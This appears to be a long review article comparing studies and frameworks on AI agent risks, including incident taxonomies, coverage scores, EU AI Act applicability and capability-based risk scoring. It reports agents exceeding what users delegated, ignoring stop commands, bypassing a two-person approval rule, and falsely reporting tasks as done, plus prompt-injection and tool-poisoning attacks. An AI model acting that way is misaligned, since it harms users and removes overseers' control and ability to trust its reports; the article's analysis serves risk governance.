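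The developers mainly noticed problems that could stop an agent from working or deter clients. Inaccurate output came up in 19 interviews, because errors accumulate when an agent takes many steps. Sixteen developers mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information. Ten worried about the outside tools and data that their agents used. The Atlas calls this risk an attack on external resources, but the researchers also include apparent accidents in this category, such as an agent that tried to find and delete a root folder.

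Some concerns did not fully fit the Atlas. Developers described agents that broke the rules set for them, errors that spread from one component to the next, and delays that grew with every added tool.

In the ranking exercise, developers prioritized risks that threatened the quality of the agent's work (14 developers), its adoption by users (13), its safe operation in production (12) or compliance with regulations (11). They also tended to rank a risk higher if they didn't know how to fix it. One developer put off the risk of an agent exploiting users' trust because it belonged to a later stage of the product's road map. Each developer ranked five risks, which the researchers picked at random from those the developer had rated relevant, so the exercise explains why developers prioritize some risks over others but can't produce an overall ranking.

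Developers paid less attention to job losses and users' privacy. Many mentioned leaks, but they were thinking mainly of company repositories and customer data, which clients expect them to protect. Lee and colleagues suggest that product teams had few occasions to raise a harm that didn't affect the product, and don't conclude that developers were unaware of wider harms.

Developers also had practical reasons for not addressing risks. Twenty-two said safeguards added engineering work, and 12 described a trade-off with performance, since an agent with fewer tools is safer but less useful. Fifteen said they had limited ownership of some risks, either because another team had built the component or because the risk seemed to be somebody else's job. One team's agent depended on a tool with a vulnerability that was "not a priority" for the tool's developers, so the team had to work around it.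 A developer who relies on another company's plug-in probably has even less influence.

All 35 developers worked for one company and had already dealt with such risks, so developers elsewhere may well notice fewer. The questionnaire may also have reminded the 35 developers of risks they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

### Scenarios from 2,078 job tasks

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) looked for risks that might not have happened yet. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and had the language model GPT-4o mini write up to five ways in which an agent doing or assisting with each task could cause harm, which produced 8,356 scenarios. The model also labelled each scenario's severity and whether the agent replaced or assisted the worker.

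To check the results, 45 workers from ten occupations each rated the plausibility of ten scenarios from their own line of work. The average rating was 4.03 out of 5. Workers in the same occupation rated the same ten scenarios, so the check covered only about 100 in total.

The researchers added 222 workplace incidents from public databases and 11 cases of agent failure from the *Agents of Chaos* study. They then tried to fit everything into an existing 12-category taxonomy of generative AI risks, and based new categories or subcategories on the scenarios that didn't fit. The extended taxonomy has 15 categories covering errors by the agent and harms to workers, organisations and society.

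The paper's main text doesn't state how many scenarios the older taxonomy failed to place, so it is hard to judge how badly that taxonomy needed extending. A usability test suggests that it could place most of them, at least loosely. In the test, 26 workers each classified five risks under three taxonomies and could answer that no category fit well. They found a category in 97.7% of cases with the new taxonomy and 96.2% with the older one, a difference of two classifications out of 130. They also rated the new taxonomy slightly easier to use, at an average of 5.75 out of 7 compared with 5.46.

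The MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy did about as well on this measure, at 96.9%, but workers put 52% of the risks into one of its seven domains, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A taxonomy can therefore cover nearly every risk and still not be very informative. A family doctor who took part said the MIT taxonomy drew attention to the technical failure when the risk to patients was what mattered.

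La Malfa and colleagues also compared their 15 categories with ten earlier frameworks, including AIR 2024 and the MIT repository. Nine of the ten fully covered discriminatory outcomes, and seven covered physical risks. Only two fully covered erroneous actions by an agent, and none fully covered operational failures, such as disruption to a company's work. This is good evidence that general frameworks neglect mistakes in ordinary office work. It is weaker evidence about taxonomies designed for agents, because the comparison left out most of them, including Microsoft's and OWASP's. The researchers also used their own categories as the standard, which favours their taxonomy.

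### Why 30.6% is not a workplace rate

Erroneous actions, such as an agent misreading data or a person's intent or giving bad advice, make up 30.6% of the generated scenarios. Capability erosion, in which workers lose their skills or their ability to oversee the agent, makes up another 21.3%.

These percentages describe scenarios that a language model wrote in response to a prompt, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against treating them as rates of harm. Each task could contribute at most five scenarios, no matter how many people do it. The prompt also included an instruction to consider how people interact with agents, which probably made scenarios about workers who stop checking more common. A different model or prompt could have produced different percentages.

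The real incidents include risks that the method missed. None of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell into the taxonomy's category for geopolitical and security risks, which the researchers created from incidents alone.

### What users could see, stop and undo

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is based on 695 incidents, selected from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, in which a failure harmed someone who used or encountered an agent. Its definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots, smart speakers and driver-assistance systems.

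Wang and colleagues grouped the failures by stage, using Amershi and colleagues' guidelines for human-AI interaction. The guidelines have a separate stage for what users should know before they start, but the researchers merged it with the next stage because questions such as what an agent can do remain open while it works. They also recorded whether the user took part in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy) or the agent took the lead (high autonomy). One incident can have several failure modes.

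| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear whether the user is dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| During interaction | Unclear where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| During interaction | Limited view of what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| During interaction | Insufficient means to pause or constrain it | 81 | 36 |
| During interaction | Agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
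| When wrong | Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 |
| When wrong | Error is visible, but too late to stop | 60 | 54 |
| When wrong | Attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 |
| When wrong | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts from its intended role | 56 | 13 |
| Over time | Permission given for one purpose extends to others | 44 | 28 |
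| Over time | Unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency | 54 | 5 |

These categories describe the user's situation in more detail than most technical lists do. When the office assistant deletes records that the worker wanted to archive, an analyst could record that it exceeded her request, that she learned of the deletion too late and that she couldn't recover the records. Each problem calls for a different remedy. A stop button would have helped if she had been watching, for instance, but once the records were deleted she would need a backup.

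Stop commands can fail. A director at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox, and the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down, it had deleted more than 200 messages. Classifying the incident as "excessive agency" would do little to show that she had tried to stop the agent and failed.

Wang and colleagues tested their categories more thoroughly than most. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents, and their agreement on the failure modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Neither the MIT repository nor the Agent Incident Registry has had an independent test of this kind. However, the two researchers had also developed the categories, so outsiders might agree less often.

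The team also examined 280 records that its search had not selected. Of these, 23 belonged in the study, and all fitted the existing categories. If the sample was typical, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones. The list of categories therefore looks fairly complete for publicly reported failures, but the counts are less reliable.

All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. The researchers note that this partly reflects how they built the taxonomy, because 453 of the 695 incidents involved low autonomy. High-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so differences between the groups may come from newer products or changes in what journalists report.

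### Tool errors on Reddit

Users can describe failures that no journalist would cover. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) started with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A Gemini model picked out and summarised 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI or distress about it. It then extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged similar ones and arranged the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing taxonomy.

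One of the 12 categories covers autonomous agents, tool execution and physical devices. It has separate entries for tool-calling errors, for agents that take unwanted actions or get stuck in loops, and for vehicles and smart devices. Posts about tool errors often describe an agent that fails at a task but reports success. In one case, an agent repeatedly said that a system was "fully set up", but the user's tests showed that the system had no backend. An assistant could similarly report that it had filed an expense claim when the plug-in had returned an error, and the worker might not find out until the claims deadline had passed.

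Some posts describe attacks that the user didn't recognise at first. One coding agent got an error message during an installation and tried to fix the problem by running a command from the message, which gave an attacker access to the user's computer. If the user hadn't known these details, they might have reported only that the installation went wrong.

Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit taxonomy with the MIT repository's 24 subdomains and judged that it fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including AI welfare and the centralisation of power. Within the partly covered subdomains, it includes cyberattacks but not weapons development, and poor transparency by platforms but not the difficulty of interpreting a model. Some of these subjects did appear in posts, but too rarely to produce a category. The Reddit taxonomy also has entries that the MIT taxonomy lacks,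 such as the burden on workers whose managers adopt AI too early.

The post counts are an imperfect measure of AI harm. When the researchers checked 50 posts that the model had selected as describing AI harm, they found that only 70% did. They meant the later sorting into categories to remove some of these errors. In a sample of 60 posts, 89.2% of the model's category labels were correct. The "user frustration" category covers 45% of the posts, and many of these are ordinary product complaints. Reddit's users are also younger, better educated, and more often male and American than the general population.

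### Responsibility, recourse and skill

Together, the studies give more weight than most technical lists to the circumstances around an agent's mistake, such as **unclear responsibility** for it. Eight of the IBM developers raised this problem, and they disagreed about who was responsible. One said an agent was only a tool, so the office worker was to blame if it didn't work well. Another wanted to separate the agent's errors from the user's because a company shouldn't fire an employee for something the agent did.

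In December 2025, an Amazon engineer assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated part of the system, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The engineer had the access legitimately but hadn't made the decision, and the required second person was never involved. Wang and colleagues argue that whoever configured the agent is partly responsible in such cases.

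**Lack of recourse** means a harmed person can't reverse an action, correct a record or get help. In another of Wang and colleagues' incidents, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list, and couldn't restore their place when its user asked it to. The stranger would have had no obvious way to complain.

The Reddit taxonomy lists a lack of human recourse, appeal or customer support under platform governance, next to wrongful account bans and excessive moderation. This entry may therefore mostly reflect disputes between users and platforms. Over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing. Someone like Dana, whose assistant revealed her clinic visit, could post about the disclosure only if she found out.

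**Loss of skill** and **misplaced reliance** are harder to document. In La Malfa and colleagues' scenarios, 1,420 of the 1,782 cases of capability erosion concern workers who stop questioning or checking what an agent produces. If workers stop checking, human approval would be a weaker safeguard, even if the approval screen showed all the right information. The effect is plausible, and research on automation has described it since the 1980s, but these cases come from generated scenarios.

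The incident records so far provide little evidence of skill loss. Only five of the 54 dependency incidents involved high autonomy, and most of the others concern emotional attachment to chatbots. The main high-autonomy example is a driver who died in 2016 after months of using Tesla's Autopilot. None of the four studies followed workers over time to see whether their skills declined. The evidence justifies a category for skill loss, but doesn't show how common it is among people who use office assistants.

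Technical lists do cover some of this. IBM's Atlas includes accountability, over-reliance and effects on human agency. OWASP's agentic list has an entry for people trusting an agent too much, and Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy includes an organisation's loss of knowledge. However, only eight developers discussed accountability as a concern even though the questionnaire included it, so adding a category to a list may not be enough to make a product team act on it.

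### The case for a separate layer

Someone defending the technical lists could reply that these problems come from how companies deploy the tools. The same expenses plug-in might leave staff at one company unable to check a claim, but have no such effect at another that trains its staff and rotates the work. A security engineer can't fix this in the plug-in's code. On this view, a technical taxonomy should cover what the agent and its tools do, and a separate layer should cover the effects on people and organisations.

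La Malfa and colleagues use this kind of structure, with layers for technical capability, human interaction and effects on wider systems. It suits skill loss well, since the model placed 91% of the capability erosion scenarios in the human interaction layer. It suits erroneous actions less well, since the model placed 45% of those scenarios in the technical layer and 51% in the human interaction layer. These figures describe only the generated scenarios, but the split makes sense because an agent's wrong recommendation may cause no harm until a worker accepts it, and the worker may accept it because of how the agent presented it.

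Recourse is also partly a technical matter. A worker can recover deleted records only if the plug-in keeps a copy, which its developer must decide in advance. Some of the IBM developers had designed their agents' actions to be reversible, though others said this was not always possible. A complaints procedure for outsiders has to come from the organisation that deploys the agent. Unclear responsibility is also only partly a technical problem. Logs can record which identity an agent used and who approved an action, but someone still has to decide who pays for the damage.

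A separate layer is therefore reasonable if each technical entry links to the possible effects on people. For example, the entry for a "delete" function could link to one on who can restore the data and how an affected person can ask for this. Without such links, people could easily treat the second layer as somebody else's job. One IBM developer said he could make an agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible, but that when it wasn't reproducible, this was "basically the organization's responsibility".

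## How much of the agent risk the frameworks cover

La Malfa and colleagues compared ten earlier frameworks against their own 15 categories. Any coverage figure depends on the standard used and the rule for what counts as a match, so two studies can give the same framework very different scores without either making a mistake.

### Two directions of comparison

A company with its own list of risks can note which outside frameworks recognise each one. This shows how widely other organisations share its concerns, and which law or standard it could cite to justify a test. But if the company forgot to list planted instructions, the table has no row for them and still looks complete. To find the omission, the company has to go through somebody else's full list and look for each entry in its own.

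Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) made both comparisons in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. They work for Eticas, which sells AI audits. The taxonomy has ten categories and 70 subcategories, and it separates each risk from the mechanisms that produce it. The researchers matched the eight public categories to 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. For the reverse comparison, they chose NIST's Generative AI Profile because its 12 risk areas form a short, fixed list that Eticas didn't write.

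Eticas directly covers seven of the 12 areas, partly covers four and does not cover one, intellectual property. That is 58% coverage counting only direct matches, or 92% including partial ones. One of its subcategories includes leaks of confidential business information, but the researchers say that an audit of a system can't measure copyright and patent problems. They would rather report the gap than claim a weak match.

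NIST's profile has no area for agents, so checking against it doesn't show whether Eticas has left out any agent risks. A company whose assistant uses plug-ins would learn more from a check against all ten entries in OWASP's agentic list. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match several of those entries to their categories, but NIST's profile is the only framework they check in full.

### What the Eticas crosswalk shows about agents

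The Eticas category "Agentic AI" covers systems that plan, call outside tools and carry out several steps with reduced human involvement. One of its examples is an agent that has delete permissions and reads too much into an instruction, which is close to the deleted-records test case. The table gives each framework's best match with any part of this category.

| Best match with "Agentic AI" | Frameworks |
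|---|---|
| Close | AIUC-1 (a certification standard for agents), the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Profile, OWASP's agentic Top 10, AIR 2024, IBM's AI Risk Atlas |
| Weak | EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| None | ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for how organisations manage AI), NIST's Generative AI Profile, the MIT repository, the OECD's AI principles, the Council of Europe's AI convention, China's TC260 framework, the W3C's privacy vocabulary, four IEEE standards |

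Galdon Clavell and colleagues call this a structural gap. Governments and standards bodies take years to negotiate a text, while companies began using agents widely within about 18 months. According to the paper, only the lists built for agents and IBM's atlas cover the category directly, and all of them date from 2025 or later.

The table doesn't quite support that statement, because it also shows a close match for AIR 2024, which draws on policies from 2023 and 2024. The match is probably due to AIR 2024's category for autonomous unsafe operation. Most of the pattern holds despite this one older exception, but the exception shows that a framework can address some agent risks even if it wasn't written for agents.

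The lack of a match for the MIT repository is harder to explain. Eticas's category includes failures among several agents, and MIT has a subdomain for multi-agent risks, so at least a weak match seems justified. The researchers matched the frameworks by hand and describe the results as tentative, so the missing match may be an oversight.

A framework needs to match only one subcategory to get a close match for the whole category, so even a close match is weak evidence of how much of the category it covers. The matches for ISO/IEC 42001 also seem inconsistent. Eticas gives the standard a close match for unequal treatment of protected groups because the standard requires organisations to assess the impact of their AI systems, although it doesn't list the risks they should look for. The same requirement would presumably apply to an organisation that runs an agent, yet the standard gets no match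 for agentic AI.

The result also depends on how Eticas defines its categories. It files several of OWASP's agent risks, including tool misuse and memory poisoning, under "Security and Misuse". The EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and both NIST documents have close matches in that category. An instruction planted in an email would probably belong there too, so the lack of a match for NIST's profile under agentic AI doesn't mean NIST ignores such attacks.

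The number of matches for agentic AI is not unusually low either. "Agentic AI" has close matches in five frameworks, while "Environmental Impact" has them in only four, none of them a law or certifiable standard. Yet the researchers describe "Environmental Impact" as the category with the cleanest agreement. The publication dates are better evidence for their argument than the number of empty cells.

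Galdon Clavell and colleagues regard naming a risk as the easy part of an audit. They demonstrate the rest of the process on leaks of personal data, using published test results for an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed an email address from its context in 0% of trials when given no examples of a model doing so, 51% when given one, and 84% when given three. Eticas converts these rates into severity scores and gives the worst possible grade, because an average would hide how few examples it took to make the model leak the address.

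Eticas has run this process from start to finish only for parts of privacy and bias. Agentic AI is not among the five core areas of its testing method, although the paper mentions pilot work. A client could therefore find a category that fits the deleted records but no established test to help prevent the deletion. Outsiders can't fully check the taxonomy because Eticas keeps 38 of the 70 subcategories and most of the mechanisms private.

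### Scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, produced numerical scores. They drew up a list of 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together, and scored 16 frameworks on each threat:

- 1 for minimal guidance
- 2 for moderate, indirect coverage
- 3 for a direct and specific mitigation

They count a threat as covered if the framework scores at least 2:

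coverage = number of threats with a score of 2 or 3 ÷ 193

OWASP's agentic list covered more threats than any other framework, 126 of the 193 (65.3%). It had a specific mitigation for only 28 of them, or 14.5% of the total, and gave indirect guidance on the other 98. It offered almost nothing on the remaining 67.

The next table shows how much the choice between these measures matters. The numbers of threats follow from the paper's percentages and scores.

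| Framework | Threats scoring 2 or 3 | Coverage | Threats scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list | 126 | 65.3% | 28 |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 120 | 62.2% | 9 |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a security framework for agents | 120 | 62.2% | 6 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 102 | 52.8% | 19 |
| US Government Accountability Office's AI framework | 79 | 40.9% | 0 |

The Accountability Office's framework dates from 2021, before assistants of this kind were in use. It still scores 40.9% because its general requirements for traceable records, data security and human supervision are somewhat relevant to many of the threats. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves all the technical details undefined. It could help an auditor ask who was responsible for a deleted record, but it wouldn't help an engineer decide when the assistant should ask for confirmation.

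If only specific mitigations count, MITRE ATLAS rises from fourth place to second. That ranking is probably more useful than the main one to a team designing safeguards.

The broad measure also helps explain why Nguyen and colleagues seem to rate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework higher than the Eticas crosswalk does. They give it 48.7%, while Eticas finds only a weak match with agentic AI. But most of the threats in that 48.7% scored 2, which is roughly what Eticas would call weak. Nguyen and colleagues also scored the framework together with a later NIST document on attacks against AI, so the two studies didn't assess exactly the same text.

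### A claim that the scores contradict

The paper's abstract includes the claim that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". This can't be true if coverage has the same meaning as in the 65.3% figure. The researchers divide the 193 threats into nine categories. If category *k* contains nₖ threats and OWASP covers a share cₖ of them, its overall coverage is:

(n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + … + n₉c₉) ÷ 193

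The 65.3% figure is a weighted average of OWASP's coverage in each category. An average can't be higher than the largest value in it, so OWASP must cover at least 65.3% of the threats in at least one category.

The category scores show that OWASP covers a majority of the 19 threats involving identity and provenance. Its average score on them is 2.16, so its scores add up to about 41. If it covers *m* of these threats, its total can be at most 3 for each of them and 1 for each of the others, or 19 + 2*m*. A total of 41 therefore requires *m* to be at least 11.

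The likely explanation is in the caption of a chart that averages each category's scores across all 16 frameworks. According to the caption, no category reaches 1.6, the level at which a majority of frameworks would provide meaningful coverage. The abstract seems to restate this claim about how many frameworks address a category as a claim about how much of a category any one framework addresses.

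Even the claim in the caption is uncertain, because the number of frameworks that cover a category can't be worked out from an average. If nine of the 16 frameworks scored 2 on every threat in a category and the rest scored 1, a majority would cover it and the average would be 1.56. If five scored 3 and the rest scored 1, the average would be higher, at 1.63, but a majority wouldn't cover it. Memory poisoning, the best-covered category, has an average of 1.58, so a majority may or may not cover it.

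The averages are still useful for comparing categories. Non-determinism, where an agent may act differently when it gets the same request twice, has the lowest average at 1.23. Data leakage is next at 1.34. Both problems matter to an office assistant, although many of the threats in these categories concern more specialised systems.

### How the 193 threats were chosen

Nguyen and colleagues wrote an 86-chapter description of multi-agent systems, then used a generative AI model to search it for threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. In the abstract they mention validation by "domain experts", but in the method section they describe a first review by one professional with an NVIDIA certification. They also warn that the threats are plausible ways to attack a system and may not correspond to weaknesses in any actual product.

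Some of the threats would concern anyone who uses plug-ins, such as approval prompts that a user could read carefully and still not know what she was approving. One prompt reads "Update customer record" without showing that the agent will directly alter a live database. Another reads "Schedule follow-up emails" but conceals calls to five tools, including one that queries 50,000 customer records.

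For five of the 193 threats, no framework scored above 1, and the researchers see these as the most urgent areas for new work. But three of the five involve two specialised planning methods that an office tool such as an expenses assistant probably wouldn't use. Another is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a leftover category that a framework could hardly address specifically.

The number of threats in each category also affects the scores. Injection has seven threats and non-determinism has 34, so covering injection can add at most 3.6 percentage points to a framework's score, while covering non-determinism can add up to 17.6. This difference reflects how finely the researchers divided each subject, and nobody has shown that non-determinism causes five times as much harm.

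The instructions given to the model are a bigger limitation for someone choosing safeguards for a single assistant. They required it to explain how each threat differed from the known risks of a single AI model and to reason like an attacker, so the resulting list covers familiar attacks and ordinary mistakes less fully. OWASP's 65.3% measures its coverage of this list, and its coverage of the risks from one assistant with an expenses plug-in could be higher or lower.

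### Whether the EU AI Act reaches agents that use tools

The EU AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats this as a deliberate choice, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design. A crosswalk based on agent categories could therefore show no coverage under the Act, even though the Act applies to agents.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs include content and decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments". *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an agent meets every part of this definition. However, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had warned the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions.

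The broader reading of the definition seems more convincing for assistants that use plug-ins, though his concern is understandable, because deleting a record seems different from generating an output. With a plug-in, the model's output is the proposed tool call, which the application carries out, so the output influences a virtual environment fairly literally.

The European Commission's guidance in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also supports the broader reading. It says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, and that the existing definitions already cover agents. The law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), in which "brokers" means agents and "RIA" means the Act, describes agents as fully covered. The Commission is more cautious and calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

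An agent that falls within the Act may have to meet only some of its requirements. The prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply to agents. Transparency rules have also applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission, those obligations will take effect on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

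Under the EU AI Act, whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* contrasts an agent that summarises internal documents, which may be subject to few legal duties, with one that screens job applicants, which may be high-risk. An assistant that files expense claims is probably closer to the first. Even if the assistant deleted records that the worker wanted to archive, the Act's requirements for human oversight and accuracy in high-risk systems would probably not apply.

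Connecting a new tool can change an agent's risk classification. If an employer gave an office assistant access to hiring records and asked it to rank applicants, the assistant could become a high-risk system without any change to the model. AAIF recommends reviewing the classification whenever an agent's tools, data access or purpose change. This is sensible, but a company that sells a general office assistant may not know which plug-ins its customers connect.

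It is also unsettled, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, whether such a company can avoid the high-risk category by stating an intended use outside it, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the agent. If the stated use is decisive, a company could rule out hiring in its documentation and leave customers to connect the hiring tools. It could face duties for a use it never planned if authorities go by actual use instead.

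The Act does consider tools when it regulates the underlying models. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when officials designate it as posing systemic risk. The model's provider must then manage risks that include its use in agents. Staes-Polet (2025), in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, describes how separate chapters of the Act cover the model and the agent built on it. But the model's provider may know very little about a particular customer's plug-ins. Mila's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* similarly notes that design choices and deployment settings are spread across the value chain.

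Policy researchers Gardhouse and Oueslati argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that the Act's drafters didn't have agents in mind. They see critical gaps concerning performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. One example is harm that emerges only when agents interact, although no single output is harmful. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges this risk but gives no guidance on how to reduce it or whether the model's provider is responsible. The clinic disclosure raises a similar problem with one agent and several tools.

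The criticism that the Act's rules don't yet deal well with agents is compatible with the view that the Act already applies to them. Staes-Polet, Gardhouse and Oueslati, who all wrote as members of The Future Society, can hold both views. *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes agents as subject to several overlapping laws, though none was written specifically for them.

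The plug-in's provider may have fewer duties than the providers of the model and the assistant. Software that only stores expense claims doesn't infer anything from its input, so it probably isn't an AI system under the Act's definition. If its provider rewrote the tool's description and the assistant began attaching unrelated files, the rules for AI systems would apply to the assistant but might not apply to the company that made the change. A user harmed by the change might have a better claim under data-protection law or a contract.

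## Extensions that classify agents by what they can do

Under the EU AI Act, adding a tool to an office assistant can move it into the high-risk class even if the model stays the same. In some recent proposals, an assessor starts the whole assessment by listing what an agent can do and what it has permission to access, then works out the risks from that list. OWASP's "excessive agency" already treats surplus functions and permissions as a cause of damage, but only as one entry among other risks. The newer proposals organise all risks by function and permission, so a new product doesn't necessarily need a new category.

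### From a capability to its controls

The most detailed of these proposals is the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, by Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. They wrote it for governance teams that have to approve many agents. It describes an agent through three elements:

- its components, which are the model, tools, instructions and memory
- its design, meaning how agents connect, what access each one has and how people monitor them
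- its capabilities, the actions it can carry out on its own, such as planning, making payments, running code or managing files

Khoo and colleagues focus on capabilities because tools are a poor basis for rules. Several search tools do the same job, while a single MCP server for GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit code. Separate rules for every tool would soon be inconsistent or out of date.

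An element can fail in three ways: the agent performs badly, someone manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. Each failure leads to at least one of nine "hazards", which is Khoo and colleagues' term for impacts, such as exposed data or fraud, rather than their sources. An organisation combines an element, a failure and an impact into a risk, and records it in a register. The researchers suggest keeping only risks that research or a real case supports.

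For the expenses plug-in, the assistant's capability to manage files and data adds an entry for unintended overwriting or deletion. If the assistant can also make payments, two more entries apply, one for transactions outside its approval limits and one for leaked payment credentials. The tools component adds an entry for poisoned tools.

The organisation then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets a threshold for each. Risks that meet the thresholds require controls, which the register lists beside them. Some controls are mandatory, some are standard practice that a team may adapt, and others are only for high-risk systems.

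Khoo and colleagues demonstrate this on two hypothetical agents. A research agent that searches the web has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 meet the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. A coding agent has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 meet the thresholds. The coding agent's company also sets a lower threshold for likelihood, so the difference partly reflects that company's greater caution.

This method handles the deleted records better than a list of attacks would. Khoo and colleagues attribute the coding agent's deletion risk either to a failure of the agent itself or to manipulation, so a team would consider the risk even if nobody had thought of an attacker. The method handles a dishonest worker's false claims less well. It includes fraud among the impacts, but the assistant, the tool and the outside world may all be behaving as expected.

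### Sorting tools by function and access

In January 2025, about 140 experts met at a workshop to discuss how to classify the tools that agents use. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* reports seven approaches, including classifying tools by what they do, what they can access, how reliable they are or how easily people can monitor them.

NIST developed two of these into tables. The first sorts tools by whether they help a model perceive its environment, reason or act. An internal database is a sensor, while a calendar connection is a "software extension" for taking action. The expenses plug-in would need two entries, since looking up a claim is perception and filing one is action. Separate entries help if a developer wants to tell customers exactly which functions an integration provides.

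The second table combines a tool's permissions with the environment it works in.

| Environment | Read-only | Constrained write access | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Retrieving stored documents | Using one application's interface | Coding in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research | Using a browser | Operating a computer |

An assistant that can file claims but not delete them belongs in the middle column. Its row is harder to choose because, although the employer may trust the ledger, the receipts in it come from restaurants, hotels and suppliers. Once the assistant reads an invoice from a stranger, the environment is no longer fully trusted, and even a read-only assistant could repeat false information hidden in the invoice.

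Reversibility is one of the questions in the workshop's risk-based approach, along with how severe the harm could be and whether its effects would last. Neither table includes reversibility. NIST explains that a classification by risk depends on how the tool is deployed. For example, whether a "delete" function is reversible depends on whether the product keeps backups, so the function's name or code alone may not be enough to classify it. Some participants suggested combining several classifications, which is roughly what scoring schemes do.

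### Scoring the expenses assistant

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. It is separate from Khoo and colleagues' framework, which is also abbreviated ARC. An assessor also records the agent's autonomy on a five-level scale, and at the highest level the user can only watch.

Suppose the assistant can at first only look up the worker's own claims, and only when she asks. Her employer later allows it to approve and pay claims up to a limit, but she can still intervene. To keep the example simple, the assistant has no access to mail or a calendar. The scores below follow a plain reading of the rubric.

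| Dimension | Read-only | Payment rights | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | She directs each lookup, but the assistant can start payments |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | It decides about individual claims |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | 2 | Lookups are separate, while a payment triggers other steps |
| Action authority | 1 | 3 | It can now execute transactions |
| System reach | 3 | 3 | Another company runs the plug-in |
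| Blast radius | 1 | 2 | A mistake could now affect a department's budget |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 | It remembers the current session |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | The company might recover a mistaken payment |
| Control authority | 1 | 1 | It controls no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | Claims are confidential |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | 1 | It sees only the ledger |
| Data egress paths | 2 | 2 | Answers go to her and queries go to the provider |
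| **Total** | **17** | **23** | |
| **Average** | **1.42** | **1.92** | |
| **Risk tier** | **3 (high)** | **3 (high)** | |

Payment rights add six points but don't change the assistant's tier. In TrustX, a single score of 3 makes an agent high-risk, and the read-only assistant already has one because another company owns the plug-in. If the employer ran the ledger itself and that score fell to 1, payment rights would raise the assistant's average from 1.25 to 1.75 and move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

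Liu and colleagues call this the "critical dimension" approach, and it is meant to stop low scores from hiding a serious danger. In one of their examples, a system that advises professionals using regulated data has an average score of only 1.42 but still counts as high-risk. This seems right, since a system's poor memory doesn't make a leak of medical records less harmful.

The average never affects the tier under the published rules. It can reach the 1.5 threshold for medium risk only if at least one dimension scores 2 or 3, and either score already puts the agent above Tier 1, the low-risk tier. The tier is therefore the highest score on any dimension, with some adjustment for autonomy.

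The tiers are coarse, however. Liu and colleagues classify seven typical kinds of agent and rate four as high-risk, three as medium-risk and none as low-risk. High-risk agents call for controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring, which may be excessive for an assistant that can only look up lunch receipts. A separate checklist includes financial transactions and affects which controls TrustX recommends, so payment rights would still make some difference. But a company that looked only at the tier would miss the change.

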